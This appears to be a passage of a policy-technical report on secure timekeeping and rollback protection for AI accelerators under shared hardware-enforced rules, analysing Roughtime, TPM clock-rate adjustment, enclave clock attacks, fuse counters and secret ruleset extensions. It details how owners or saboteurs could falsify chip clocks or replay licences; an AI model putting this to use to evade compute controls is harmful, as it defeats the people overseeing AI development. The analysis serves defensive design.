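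### Signed time from outside

The factory could set the date when it loads the approvers' keys. If the clock ever loses that date, the device needs a time authority to restore it. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) lacks essential security features, and a newer standard, Network Time Security (NTS), adds a way to authenticate the server. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) identifies two remaining gaps. A device using NTS can't tell when an authenticated server is giving the wrong time. A device that has lost the date also can't properly check the certificate of the server that would restore it, because certificates have start and end dates.

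Roughtime is a protocol for devices in that position. The device stores a list of time servers and their public keys, which ideally never change. It sends a server a request containing a nonce, and the server returns a signed reply that includes the time, a margin of error and a value derived from the request. The signature proves that the server produced the reply after it received the nonce. The server can sign many requests together to save computation.

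A device can also query several servers in a chain, using each reply to generate the nonce for the next request. This proves the order of the replies. If a later reply gives an earlier time, by more than the margins of error allow, at least one server was wrong, and the device has signed evidence that it can show to anyone.

Roughtime could suit a group of states that distrust each other's clocks. If five approvers each ran a server, the device could take the median of the five times. Two dishonest approvers could not push the median outside the range of the three honest times. The approvers would still need to agree on who maintains the list of servers and what happens to a server caught giving false times. The Roughtime specification leaves both questions open. They would also have to keep the servers' signing keys safe for as long as the chips were in use.

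Roughtime is more mature than most of the parts a dated ruleset needs. The IESG, the body that approves internet standards, accepted it as an experimental specification in March 2026 (*Document Action*, 2026). An engineer who forwarded the notice to another mailing list added that cloud and content-delivery networks already use it widely. The specification is experimental because engineers still need experience of running it, including maintaining lists of trusted servers and handling reports of misbehaviour.

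A chip could also get the time from navigation satellites, which broadcast it to anyone with a suitable receiver. The receiver doesn't have to send anything out. Ordinary GPS signals can be forged, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* names two services that may be harder to forge. These are Satellite Time and Location and the authenticated signals (OSNMA) of Galileo, the European Union's navigation system. It discusses them for checking a chip's location, but the same signals carry the time. The approvers would have to trust whoever operates the satellites, and some states might object to relying on another bloc's satellites. Each site would also need an antenna and perhaps a subscription.

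Authentication stops an attacker from forging a satellite signal, but not from recording a real one and playing it back later. The report notes that defending against this may require a secure clock near the chip. A satellite signal can therefore correct a clock that is already roughly right, but it can't replace the clock.

A public blockchain, a shared record to which many computers add a new block of entries at intervals, can also serve as evidence of time. Petrie and Aarne suggest it for the compulsory delay in their compute caps, where the owner has to show that outside data is old enough and could do so with a fingerprint of the data in an old block. The approvers would have to trust that the network's participants put roughly accurate times on their blocks, and that the chip can tell the real chain from one the owner made up.

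### Not earlier than, but how much later?

Suppose a chip receives a message dated 1 June with a genuine signature from an honest time authority. The authority does not sign future dates, so the current date must be 1 June or later. The message can't show how much later, because it would look the same if the chip's owner had recorded it and held it back until December.

A satellite signal, a block in a blockchain and a ruleset with a signing date also prove that it is at least a certain time. Under default to lock, however, the chip has to establish that it is not yet past 31 March. An owner who wants the chip to keep running can withhold every message dated April or later and continue to supply genuine messages from March. If the chip has no reliable clock of its own, the owner can keep it running this way indefinitely.

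Default to release has the opposite requirement. The rule should stay in force until the date has passed, and a signed message dated 1 April is enough to prove that it has. The owner wants the rule to end, so the owner will make sure the message arrives. A chip under release could therefore manage without a clock, and the approvers would only have to trust the time authority not to sign a date too early. Petrie and Aarne's use of the blockchain also works because the owner wants to show that enough time has passed.

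To rule out a much later date, the chip needs a reply to a question it has only just asked. It generates a nonce, sends it to the time authority, and measures how long the signed answer takes. Call the time in the answer T and the wait d. The authority must have signed after the nonce existed and before the answer arrived, so on arrival the true time lies between T and T + d. If the chip then counts e seconds on an oscillator that is wrong by at most a fraction r, the true time lies between

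T + e(1 − r) and T + d + e(1 + r).

If the chip defaults to lock or baseline, it should act when the later of these two times reaches the expiry date. If it defaults to release, it should wait until the earlier one does. An owner who holds back the answer makes d longer, which makes a lock happen sooner but not a release.

The exchange can be slow. At a site with no internet connection, a courier could carry the nonce out on a storage device and bring the answer back a day later. If the oscillator drifts by up to 15 parts per million, the chip's estimate of the time would span one day and about four minutes after 90 days, so the chip would lock at most about a day early. The approvers need to trust the oscillator only from when the chip creates the nonce until the next exchange.

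This method doesn't work over a one-way link, because a chip that can't send a nonce can't tell a live broadcast from a recording. Dalrymple wanted a one-way link for his ten-minute updates, and Petrie and Aarne suggest one for licences, so that frequent renewals don't create a route for leaks. But an owner could record the broadcast and play it to the chip a month late. Every message would be genuine and would arrive at the expected interval, but the chip would always run last month's rules. To detect the delay, the chip would need a clock that had kept time since before the delay began.

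The table applies the argument to an owner who cuts the chip off from the outside world and also switches it off for a while.

| Time source | What it provides when it works | After isolation and a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip oscillator | Elapsed time | The length of the gap is unknown |
| Battery-backed clock | The date, once someone has set it | Still has the date while the battery lasts |
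| TPM | Elapsed time while powered | The length of the gap is unknown |
| Protected processor counter | Elapsed time since start-up | The count begins again |
| NTS or Roughtime | The date, to within the length of the exchange | No new answer can arrive |
| Authenticated satellite signal | Proof that it is at least a certain time | A recording can pass for a live signal |
| Public blockchain | Proof that it is at least a certain time | Old blocks still look valid |

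A chip could keep a count of its running time across restarts by saving it in permanent memory, but the count would leave out the time the chip spent switched off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when the power fails. The memory must also resist attempts to restore an older count, a problem related to the reuse of old licences.

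Suppose an owner installs a ruleset on 1 January that expires on 31 March, runs a thousand chips for a month, and puts them in storage on 31 January. In November the owner switches them on again without a network connection. Their clocks still show the end of January, so they can run for another 59 days under rules that expired more than seven months ago. The clocks are only counting hours in use, and the owner can save those hours up, as with the cycle licence.

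A battery would prevent this, and so would requiring the chip to complete a fresh exchange after every restart before doing any work. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes most of the second option for chips without secure memory. Each chip would generate a request containing random data at start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. If the regulator added the date to its signature, the same exchange would also set the clock. Owners whose security rules allow no data to leave the building could not use this method. Their chips' expiry dates would depend entirely on a battery and an oscillator inside an enclosure that the owner can handle for as long as they like.

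## How can a chip's clock be falsified, and who would want to?

Who gains from a wrong clock depends on what the chip does when the term ends. Under default to lock, the data centre's owner gains from a slow or stopped clock, which delays the 31 March expiry. A competitor or a hostile state gains from a fast clock, which shuts the owner's chips down early while everyone else's keep running. Default to baseline creates the same motives with less at stake. Under default to release, the owner gains from a fast clock because the rule ends sooner, and a slow clock helps anyone who wants the rule to bind the owner for longer.

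To gain an extra month on a 90-day term, an owner would have to make the clock run 25% slow throughout or stop for 30 days, which is far more error than ordinary drift causes. *SoK* sorts attacks by whether they make a clock jump, run at the wrong rate, or become less precise. Lost precision can disrupt a database but hardly matters to a rule that lasts for months, so the dangerous attacks here are jumps and wrong rates.

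The owner has the administrator's password and physical access to the machine, while a saboteur usually has to break in over a network. There are many vulnerabilities to exploit. *SoK* counts 1,198 in the Linux kernel alone between 2018 and 2023, 549 of them critical. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* follows CNAS in distinguishing owners who would cheat only if nobody found out from owners who don't mind getting caught. An owner who cheats in secret needs a false clock that passes every inspection, while a state that has decided to break an agreement openly can use any method that works.

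Designers want a clock that only moves forward, because owners who could set it back could keep the lock from ever taking effect. But this protection makes a fast clock more dangerous. If a saboteur pushes the clock to 2035, every ruleset with an end date in 2027 counts as expired, and loading the next renewal doesn't help. The chip stays locked until someone corrects the clock, and owners could use any method of setting it back to cheat. At a minimum, the chip should accept a correction only if the time authority has signed it in reply to a fresh nonce from that chip.

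### Late and missing messages

A device that sets its clock over a network has to estimate how long the messages took to travel. NTP assumes that the request and the reply took equally long. The device notes when it sent the request (T1) and when the reply arrived (T4). The server notes when it received the request (T2) and when it answered (T3). The device then moves its clock by

((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) ÷ 2.

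If the clock is right and the building's owner delays the reply by ten hours, the device sets its clock back five hours. If the owner delays the request instead, the clock goes forward five hours. The server's signature is genuine in both cases. Delaying the reply again the next day has no further effect, because the clock is already five hours slow and the same delay then produces a correction of zero.

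The error can't exceed half the longest wait the device allows, so a device that rejects replies slower than ten seconds is accurate to within five seconds. A site that relies on couriers needs a limit of days, so its chips have to allow for the whole wait, as in the nonce exchange described earlier.

Cryptography alone can't fully prevent delay attacks. According to *SoK*, researchers have proved that a protocol can rule them out completely only if its messages take the shortest path between server and device, which the internet doesn't guarantee. Querying several servers over different routes makes an attack harder, but this defence fails if one machine sits on every route, as the owner's router does in a data centre.

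An owner can also block the messages so that the clock runs uncorrected. *SoK* puts the resulting error at up to several minutes a day for cheap quartz crystals and a few seconds a day for more stable crystals kept in a small oven. A clock that loses five minutes a day would end a 90-day term seven and a half hours late. The device can easily detect that replies have stopped, but its designers still have to decide how it should respond.

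Researchers have exploited the weakness of one-way broadcasts. *SoK* describes an attack on NTP's broadcast mode in which they replayed recorded messages and kept a device's clock stuck at a single time.

### Interference by the host

An AI accelerator sits in an ordinary server, the host, whose operating system the owner controls. Most experiments with hostile hosts concern enclaves, programs that run in a protected part of a processor's memory. The operating system can't read or change an enclave, but it controls when the enclave runs. It can pause the program for a second or a week and alter the processor's time-stamp counter in the meantime. When the program resumes, it has no record of how long the pause lasted.

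*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) uses three enclaves on a local network to keep time. Each reads its processor's counter many times per millisecond. After an interruption, an enclave treats its time as unreliable, stops answering requests, and fetches the time from one of the other two. If all three have been interrupted at once, it contacts an outside time authority. To catch a counter that runs at the wrong rate, the enclave also counts how many additions the processor completes in about two milliseconds, and it shuts down if the two measures differ by more than 5%.

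In tests without an attacker, each clock's average error stayed under half a millisecond, and the worst single error was about 28 milliseconds. The 5% tolerance is loose for an expiry date, however, because a clock running almost 5% slow would stretch a 90-day term to almost 95 days.

*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) tested Triad under attack, which Fernandez and colleagues had not done. The original code wasn't public, so the researchers wrote their own version from the published description. They ran three enclaves and a time authority on one 32-core Intel server and gave the attacker control of the operating system beneath one enclave.

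The weakness was in calibration, when each enclave works out the speed of its counter from short exchanges with the time authority. The attacker could delay some of these messages by a tenth of a second and so make the compromised enclave's clock lose 91 milliseconds every second, or gain 113.

The slow clock affected only the compromised enclave. While interruptions were frequent, that enclave kept fetching the right time from its neighbours and never fell more than about 150 milliseconds behind them. The attacker did better by letting it run with interruptions only every five minutes or so, because its clock then drifted freely. The service was also available more of the time than usual.

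After their next interruptions, the two honest enclaves jumped forward to the fast clock's false time, because a Triad enclave compares its own time with its neighbour's and keeps the later one to stop time from running backwards. An honest enclave can then pass the error on. The researchers concluded that a single compromised machine could push honest machines' clocks arbitrarily far into the future. If AI chips shared the time this way under default to lock, a saboteur who broke into one server could lock its neighbours too. Under default to release, an owner could free a whole cluster by tampering with one machine.

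Bettinger and colleagues, from the same group, published a replacement called TriHaRd in December 2025, and the INFOCOM 2026 networking conference accepted it. TriHaRd tolerates f bad hosts among 2f + 1, such as one in three or two in five. Its enclaves calibrate over about 100 seconds instead of one, then check with the time authority roughly every minute. Neighbours can confirm an enclave's time but never change it. An enclave stops giving out the time after every interruption, and every 1.5 seconds even without one, until f neighbours agree with it. It raises an alarm if the counter jumps by more than a tenth of a millisecond during an interruption.

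Without an attacker, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference on a single server. On three rented Microsoft Azure machines, they stayed within a millisecond, whereas Triad's drifted by tens of milliseconds or by whole seconds.

The team then attacked one of the three enclaves on the single server. They slowed its clock as much as they could without setting off an alarm, using a single jump each time to hide the lag. The clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the true time, whereas the same kind of attack made a Triad clock lose 93 milliseconds every second. Attempts to speed the clock up always left the compromised enclave unable to give out the time. Starting it with a false counter speed achieved little, because the longer calibration found the right speed in nearly every run. The attack did limit the compromised enclave to giving out the time only 60% of the time,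 compared with 99.98% for the honest ones.

These results are strong but cover a narrow case. The team simulated the slow-clock attack by writing the false jumps into the enclave's code, and did not repeat it on the Azure machines. They also assumed that the attacker wants the clock to stay available. That fits an owner under default to lock, provided the chip does no work without a valid time, but not a saboteur, who would be happy if the clock stopped responding.

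Cross-checking also relies on most of the hosts being honest. In an AI data centre, one owner usually runs all of them, so an owner who wants a slow clock can make every host report the wrong time. Cross-checking would help only if enough of the clocks were outside the owner's control, for instance in sealed devices that the approvers had installed.

### A clock with an adjustable speed

An enclave can also get around a hostile operating system by taking the time from a separate chip. *T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023) uses the TPM, a security chip already present in many computers. A time authority supplies the date once, when the system is set up, and the enclave then moves its clock forward using signed readings from the TPM. The host can't forge a reading, and nonces stop it from presenting an old one as new, but it carries the messages and can delay them.

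T3E limits how many times the enclave can use each reading. When the uses run out, the program has to wait for the next reading, so a host that delays the clock also delays the work. The limit is the average time the TPM takes to produce a reading, divided by the average time the program spends on each operation that needs the time. If a TPM took 200 milliseconds and each operation took two milliseconds, the limit would be 100 uses. In tests on three machines, a reading took between 30 and 402 milliseconds on average, depending on the TPM and the type of signature.

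Hamidy and colleagues acknowledge that T3E isn't completely immune to delay and may be a poor fit for programs that rarely need the time. Bettinger and colleagues add that the right limit depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. Fernandez and colleagues make a stronger criticism, that a delayed reading can be wrong by any amount if the program's user never gives up waiting.

An expiry check seldom needs to read the time. If a guarantee processor could use each reading up to 100 times and checked the date once an hour, it could rely on one reading for more than four days. A limit of one use would be better, because every check would then need a new reading, and the chip would do no work until it arrived. Waiting less than half a second an hour would barely reduce the chip's output.

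That still leaves the speed of the TPM's own clock. The TPM standard includes a command that changes this speed, so that someone can bring the clock closer to real time. A programming reference, *Class TPM2_ClockRateAdjust_REQUEST*, shows that the command needs authorisation from either the owner or the platform. Under default to lock, the owner is the person with a reason to misuse it. At the reported extreme of 32.5% slow, the clock records 0.675 of a day for each real day, so a 90-day term lasts

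90 ÷ 0.675 ≈ 133 days.

At 32.5% fast, it lasts

90 ÷ 1.325 ≈ 68 days.

An owner could therefore run the chip for 43 extra days under default to lock, or escape the rule 22 days early under default to release. The TPM's signatures would be genuine throughout.

The table's figures for the enclave experiments use the same arithmetic. Those for the TPM and Triad assume that nothing corrects the clock during the term. TriHaRd's figure depends on its regular checks with the time authority and the other enclaves.

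| Clock under attack | Error | Actual length of a 90-day term |
|---|---|---|
| TPM at its slowest | Loses 32.5% | 133 days |
| Triad enclave, slowed | Loses 91 milliseconds a second | 99 days |
| TriHaRd enclave, slowed | Stays within 130 microseconds | 90 days |
| Triad enclave, sped up | Gains 113 milliseconds a second | 81 days |
| TPM at its fastest | Gains 32.5% | 68 days |

An outside check would easily expose errors as large as the TPM's. Suppose the chip has to complete an exchange with a time authority every seven days by its own clock. If that clock ran as slowly as the slowest TPM's, the exchange would happen after about ten real days and reveal that the clock was more than three days behind. A clock that hasn't been tampered with is never that far off, so the chip could treat the error as a sign of tampering.

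### Heat, cold and supply voltage

A quartz crystal's speed varies with its temperature, which the owner controls through the cooling system. According to guidance from the chip maker Renesas, the small crystals in ordinary computers slow down in both extreme heat and extreme cold. Changing the temperature of that kind of crystal can therefore help an owner delay a lock, but not end a restriction early.

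Renesas says that manufacturers often specify a crystal tolerance of 10 parts per million at 25°C. Even a crystal that ran slow by 100 times that amount for a full 90-day term would delay expiry by only about two hours.

Lasers allow finer control, because a laser heats a crystal and the crystal's frequency changes with the power of the beam. *SoK* reports that researchers used this effect to extract cryptographic keys, and warns that an insider could use it to distort a clock without leaving any digital trace. Too low a supply voltage makes a processor miscalculate or skip instructions. If this happens while the software is updating the time, the stored time may be wrong. The attacker can't easily choose the resulting date, but a saboteur might only need the clock to jump far enough ahead.

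Engineers have built detectors for laser attacks, including an on-chip circuit that detects irregularities in the clock signal. *SoK* warns that these detectors may miss an attack on a crystal outside the chip, which is a reason to put the crystal inside the tamper-detecting enclosure.

Responding to an alarm, for example by deleting the licensing keys, can disable working chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that even rare false alarms add up in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip raised one false alarm every thousand years, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 100 working chips a year. A saboteur who could switch off the cooling might set off thousands of alarms at once.

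### How far the results carry over to AI accelerators

None of these experiments attacked the clock of an AI accelerator. The findings on delayed messages apply most directly to AI chips, because any chip that gets the time through a network its owner controls faces the same problem. The lesson from Triad, that clocks can spread a false time if they always adopt the latest one they receive, also applies directly.

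Whether an attacker can pause the program depends on the design. A guarantee processor with its own clock and its own computing power could run independently of the host, so the operating system couldn't pause it. If designers took the cheaper option and ran the checks as software on the host's CPU, the checks would have all the problems of enclaves. The TPM figures matter only for a design that gets the time from a TPM.

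The enclave experiments also leave out physical attacks on the processor. An AI chip's owner may have physical access to it for years, and would gain far more from defeating its security than most attackers gain from defeating an ordinary security chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that existing secure counters and memory were built for different threats and would become much bigger targets if they enforced rules on AI. The experiments were also short. The 2025 analysis of Triad includes an eight-hour run, whereas a ruleset might last three months.

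The closest 2026 test on accelerators, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), measures how busy they are, not whether their clocks are right. The researchers assume that a GPU can't be trusted to report on itself. Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log, a host with administrator rights can reset or forge its counters, and Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from what its confidential-computing mode is meant to withstand.

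Monfared and colleagues keep the clock outside the GPU. Another computer sends the GPU a task based on a fresh random number and times the answer. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else. The tasks include searching for numbers that meet a condition, multiplying large matrices, and computing a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result. The researchers present the timings as indications of use, not proof.

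The chain of squarings works a little like a clock, because adding more chips doesn't make it finish sooner. But like an old signed message, it proves only that some minimum time has passed, and faster hardware would reduce that minimum. It could therefore be used to lift a restriction after a set time, but not to impose one after a deadline.

### When the chip has lost the time

A flat battery, a blocked network or a failed cross-check will sometimes leave a chip without a reliable time. Designers have to decide in advance what the chip does then, and whatever they choose, someone could exploit it.

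The chip could restart its clock from the last saved time, but under default to lock this allows the storage trick described earlier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that a counter could round its value up each time the chip starts. If the clock rounded up to the next whole day, the owner would gain nothing by repeatedly switching the chip off and on. But a chip that spent seven months in storage would still lose only one day of its term, and a saboteur who could trip the power ten times a day would use up a 90-day term in nine days.

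The chip could instead assume whichever date keeps the restriction in place, as suggested earlier for a failed battery. The owner then gains nothing by cutting the power. But under default to lock, anyone who can cause a long enough power failure can lock the chips until a new licence arrives.

Under default to release, the rule would stay in force until a signed message with a later date arrived. If the time authority had closed down or lost its keys, the message would never come, and a rule meant to end by itself would last indefinitely. A permanent limit on the chip's total running time could be a backstop, but an owner could reach it early by running the chip nonstop.

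Requiring a fresh exchange with a time authority after every restart is the hardest response for an owner to exploit, whichever default the chip uses. It also gives the most power to anyone who can interrupt the connection, including the time authority itself. If the connection fails, even a chip that defaults to release will lock. After a regional blackout, every accelerator in the area would need an exchange before it could resume work.

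*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also proposes research into treating a complete loss of power as tampering, much as the fail-safe in the 2024 flexHEG memo does. Every chip would then need uninterrupted power from the factory to the data centre, and the report compares the care needed in transit to that for frozen food. It also describes enclosures that derive their key from measurements of their own physical properties, and so can protect secrets without a battery. These would help against tampering but would not help keep track of the date.

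For a lock, a short grace period looks like the most workable compromise. The chip would start up and run for, say, 72 hours without a confirmed time, then stop unless it had completed an exchange. That would cover most power cuts and network faults, and a saboteur would have to block the connection for three days to cause a shutdown. The owner would gain at most three days of work, provided the grace period didn't start again at each restart. To prevent that, the chip would have to record in permanent memory how much of the grace period it had used, and the owner must not be able to restore that memory to an earlier state.

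## Can an old rule or an old licence be used again?

An owner who can restore the chip's memory to an earlier state gets the whole grace period back. Even a perfect clock would not prevent this, because the chip would have no record of the hours it had already used.

Similar tricks could work on rules and licences. Suppose a data centre's chips run ruleset 11, which is valid until 31 March. On 1 March the approvers sign ruleset 12, which adds a cap on training runs and is valid until 30 June. On 10 March both rulesets are in date, so an owner who has installed ruleset 12 might try to load ruleset 11 again, which is a rollback. An owner whose licence has run out might present it a second time, which is a replay, or restore the memory to its state before the chip used the licence. Checking signatures doesn't help, because they are all genuine. The chip has to keep a record of what it has already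 accepted, and the owner must not be able to change that record.

### A minimum version number

Secure boot accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed, including old versions. Many chips therefore store a minimum version number, which can only rise, and do not start older firmware. Scher and Thiergart call this protection critical to firmware-based rules that change over time.

In Petrie's 2024 licensing design, the owner of a chip already in use could install the licensing firmware and then go back to an earlier signed version that did not require a licence. To prevent this, the update has to raise the minimum firmware version the chip accepts, and the regulator has to check that it did. Even after the manufacturer publishes a fix for a flawed release, a chip will keep accepting that release until its minimum is raised above it.

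The minimum version a chip accepts can be lower than the version it is running. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) presents an open design for a security block that manufacturers can build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, a chip can run release 10 with a minimum of 7, so its operator can go back to releases 7 to 9 if the new one causes problems. This would create a loophole in a shared rule. If ruleset 12 left the minimum at 11, an owner could remove the training cap until 31 March by reloading ruleset 11. To prevent this, the approvers would have to raise the minimum every time they tightened a rule, but owners could then no longer go back if the update was faulty.

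A minimum version number also can't show that a version is the latest. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz), a guide to firmware updates for small connected devices, describes an attack on a device that has been offline for a long time. The attacker offers it genuine firmware that is newer than the installed version but already out of date, and the device accepts it as current. Similarly, a chip that went into storage with ruleset 5 would accept ruleset 8, even if the approvers had since moved on to 12. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, describes a related attack, called an indefinite freeze attack, in which the attacker withholds newer files.

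An expiry date prevents an old rule or licence from being used again if the device's clock is reliable. Moran and colleagues therefore require every update to carry a higher sequence number than the last, and add an optional expiry time for devices with a secure clock. They warn that a device with a faulty time source can accept an old update as new.

### Memory that the owner can restore

The minimum version and the list of used licences are only as secure as the memory that holds them. Petrie warns that owners can easily write to ordinary flash memory. If the chip signs its records, the owner can't forge a new one but can put back an old one, because its signature is still valid.

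Running the program in a protected part of the processor doesn't solve this. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) point out in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that such protection covers a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, an attacker can replace its stored data with an older version without leaving any sign.

The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only go up and survives a loss of power. In Petrie's design, the counter could hold the serial number of the last licence used. *CRISP* (2024), which proposes a design for protecting data in cloud computing, reports that the counters in Intel's SGX were too slow and too limited in use to be practical, and that those in TPMs are slow and wear out. Counters in a protected area of some flash storage chips last much longer. Wear should matter less for licences than for software that counts every transaction, since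 a daily licence needs fewer than 2,000 increments in five years.

Designers also have to decide what the chip does when its memory and its counter disagree. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection from rollback resistance. A system that only detects rollback never runs on old data, but it may be unable to continue. A resistant system also recovers enough of the lost data to carry on. Detection would be enough to enforce a rule, because the chip could stop, but it would let a saboteur who could restore an old copy of the memory shut the chip down.

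Keshavarzi and colleagues' method recovers lost data from copies on other machines and needs no special counter. It works even if every machine rolls back at some point, provided this doesn't happen too often. One owner usually controls all the machines in an AI data centre and could roll them back often enough to defeat the method. Clocks that check each other have the same weakness.

### Counting with fuses

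A fuse protects better because the chip can burn it but nobody can restore it. The chip burns one more fuse each time the count goes up. Caliptra stores its minimum version numbers this way. Its specification recommends three copies of certain fuses, since a fuse is far more likely to fail to register a burn than to burn by itself. If the power fails during an update, the number can't fall, and the chip finishes the update when it next starts. This deals with a concern in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an attacker could time a power cut to stop a counter from saving its latest value.

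The main limit is the supply of fuses. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 50 spare bits and a three-year working life could use a new licence about every 22 days, so a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait three weeks.

New hardware can include more fuses. In his 2025 off-switch paper, Petrie estimates that 2,000 fuse bits would cover daily licences for five years (1,825 licences). He proposes this for some of the security blocks scattered across the chip, so that they wouldn't depend on random numbers. Each block would combine its own identity with its count of used licences to produce a nonce that never repeats. However, burning a fuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to disable that supply. The count would then stay the same, and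 an old licence might work again. Caliptra reads some of its fuses after burning them, and a security block could likewise refuse to add to its allowance until it had read the new fuse as burnt.

Minimum version numbers use fewer fuses because they change less often. Caliptra has a 128-bit field for the version of its main firmware, which would last more than ten years if the approvers raised the minimum once a month. A 32-bit field, the size in the specification's example, would last two years and eight months, slightly less than the three years accelerators typically stay in use. If each of Dalrymple's ten-minute updates raised the minimum, 128 fuses would run out in about 21 hours. The chip would then still reject versions below the highest number the fuses can record, but owners could switch freely between later versions.

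The manufacturer also can't lower the minimum if a release accidentally raises it too far, so its next release must have a number at least as high. An attacker with enough stolen signing keys to reach the approvers' threshold could inflate the version number on purpose, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. Every later, genuine update would then look like a rollback. On a chip that defaults to lock, the approvers' next renewal would fail and the chip would stop when its current term ended. Caliptra limits this danger for one class of firmware by also storing the highest version number the chip will accept.

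Caliptra also includes a single fuse that turns off the version check. It is meant for development, and the specification forbids manufacturers from burning it on chips they sell. States that shared a rule would want proof that no factory had burned it on any of the chips, and that owners couldn't burn it later.

### Licences that work only once

A nonce prevents replay without a record of past licences. In Petrie's off-switch, each licence is valid only for the random number the block has just produced, so a used licence would work again only if the block produced the same number twice. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Petrie assumes that 36 trillion licences already exist, which is about what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two licences a day. The chance that a new nonce matches any of the old ones is

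36 × 10^12 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 10^−25.

That is the chance for one new nonce. The chance that any two of the 36 trillion nonces match is much higher, but still only about one in 500 billion.

These odds hold only if the numbers are random. An attacker who could bias the generator would make repeats more likely, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block. The blocks with fuse counters would still reject old licences if the random generators failed.

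### Proving which version a chip runs

Counters and fuses keep a chip from returning to an earlier version, but other states also need to know that it has updated. Attestation can show them this. The chip signs a report of its current software with a private key that only it holds. The report must include a fresh nonce from whoever requested it, since the owner could otherwise send an old report.

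Petrie wants the report to include the minimum version number, which shows which rules the chip can no longer return to. The version in use shows only which rules it is running at that moment. He also proposes a report of used licences to counter stockpiling. With both, an inspector could confirm that a chip was running ruleset 12, would refuse ruleset 11, and had no unused licences in reserve.

### The advantage of installing last

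Rollback protection increases the advantage of a state that installs a new rule later than its rivals. In the example, suppose most states install ruleset 12 by 3 March, while one quietly waits until 31 March and so has four weeks without the cap. If rollback were possible, its rivals could return to ruleset 11 as soon as they found out, but a raised minimum prevents this.

Shorter terms reduce this advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the first updates might last only a month, mainly so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and that later ones could last longer. If every licence set a minimum version, as Petrie and Aarne propose, a state could delay only until its licence expired. With weekly licences that required ruleset 12 from 1 March, the late state would gain at most a week. But frequent licences are more work for operators.

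The approvers could also set a common starting time. Owners would install ruleset 12 during March, but the cap would apply only once ruleset 11 expired, so nobody would gain by installing late. This would suit planned changes to the rules. In an emergency, the approvers would have to either wait for the old ruleset to expire or accept that some states would be bound before others.

### A secret extension

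The basic flexHEG configuration lets a fraction of the approvers extend the current ruleset in a deadlock, but an approver could use an extension to cheat.

Suppose any one of three approvers can sign an extension. All three publicly sign ruleset 12. One of them also secretly signs an extension of ruleset 11 to 30 June and delivers it to one of its own data centres, which hasn't installed ruleset 12. The chips there hold a valid, unexpired ruleset and have no way to detect that ruleset 12 exists, because they haven't received it.

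One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. If an extension needs signatures from k of n approvers, k approvers must take part in any deception, but n − k + 1 can block an honest extension by refusing to sign. With five approvers, raising the threshold from two to four raises the number needed to cheat from two to four, but lowers the number needed to block from four to two. Each added signature makes a secret extension harder and gives more leverage to approvers who threaten to let the chips lock.

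A minimum version in each licence helps only if the cheating approver can't sign the licences alone. If licences need several signatures, honest approvers can insist on ruleset 12, and the hidden chips stop when their current licences run out. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests accepting a licence from any one of the major states, so that no group could switch off another state's chips. The cheating approver could then license its own data centre and set the minimum at ruleset 11.

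Attestation is another partial remedy. Each state could show that its chips had installed ruleset 12 and raised their minimum, which would make the secret extension useless on them. This would not cover chips that send no report, such as those a state claims were lost in transit but is running in a secret data centre. To find them, the other states would have to rely on chip registries and on their intelligence agencies, which the report expects to search for violations anyway.

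In the most ambitious proposal, each approver would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number or timestamp everything it signed and refuse to sign two messages that conflict. Suppose an approver's last message was number 20. If the approver signs ruleset 12 as number 21 and the secret extension as number 22, a hidden chip that last received number 20 can detect the gap and reject the extension. If the approver signs the extension first, everyone else's chips can detect the gap when ruleset 12 arrives. Each chip would need a secure record of the last number it had received from each approver.

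The report leaves the details of such a system to further research. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves that an approver signed something, but it is hard to prove that an approver did not. Proving this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. Each additional device makes this harder, and the backup copies that Petrie recommends would add more devices. Two copies that kept separate counts could each sign a different message as number 21. An approver could also try to return its signing device to an earlier state, so the device would need the same kind of counters or fuses as the AI chips.

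### Going back when a rule ends

Under default to lock, the expiry date gives some protection against rollback, because a chip that reloaded ruleset 11 on or after 1 April would stop. Under default to release, a chip that reloaded it would have no rule in force, so an owner bound by ruleset 12 until 30 June could escape three months early. Default to release therefore depends most on rollback protection, although it is the option that best protects owners.

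The same protection stops owners from reinstalling the previous version, their usual remedy for an unwelcome update. Moran and colleagues treat an update that removes a feature the owner relies on as a security threat, and suggest that a device could require authorisation from the operator as well as from the update's author. A shared rule can't include that safeguard, because it is meant to bind owners who would refuse authorisation.

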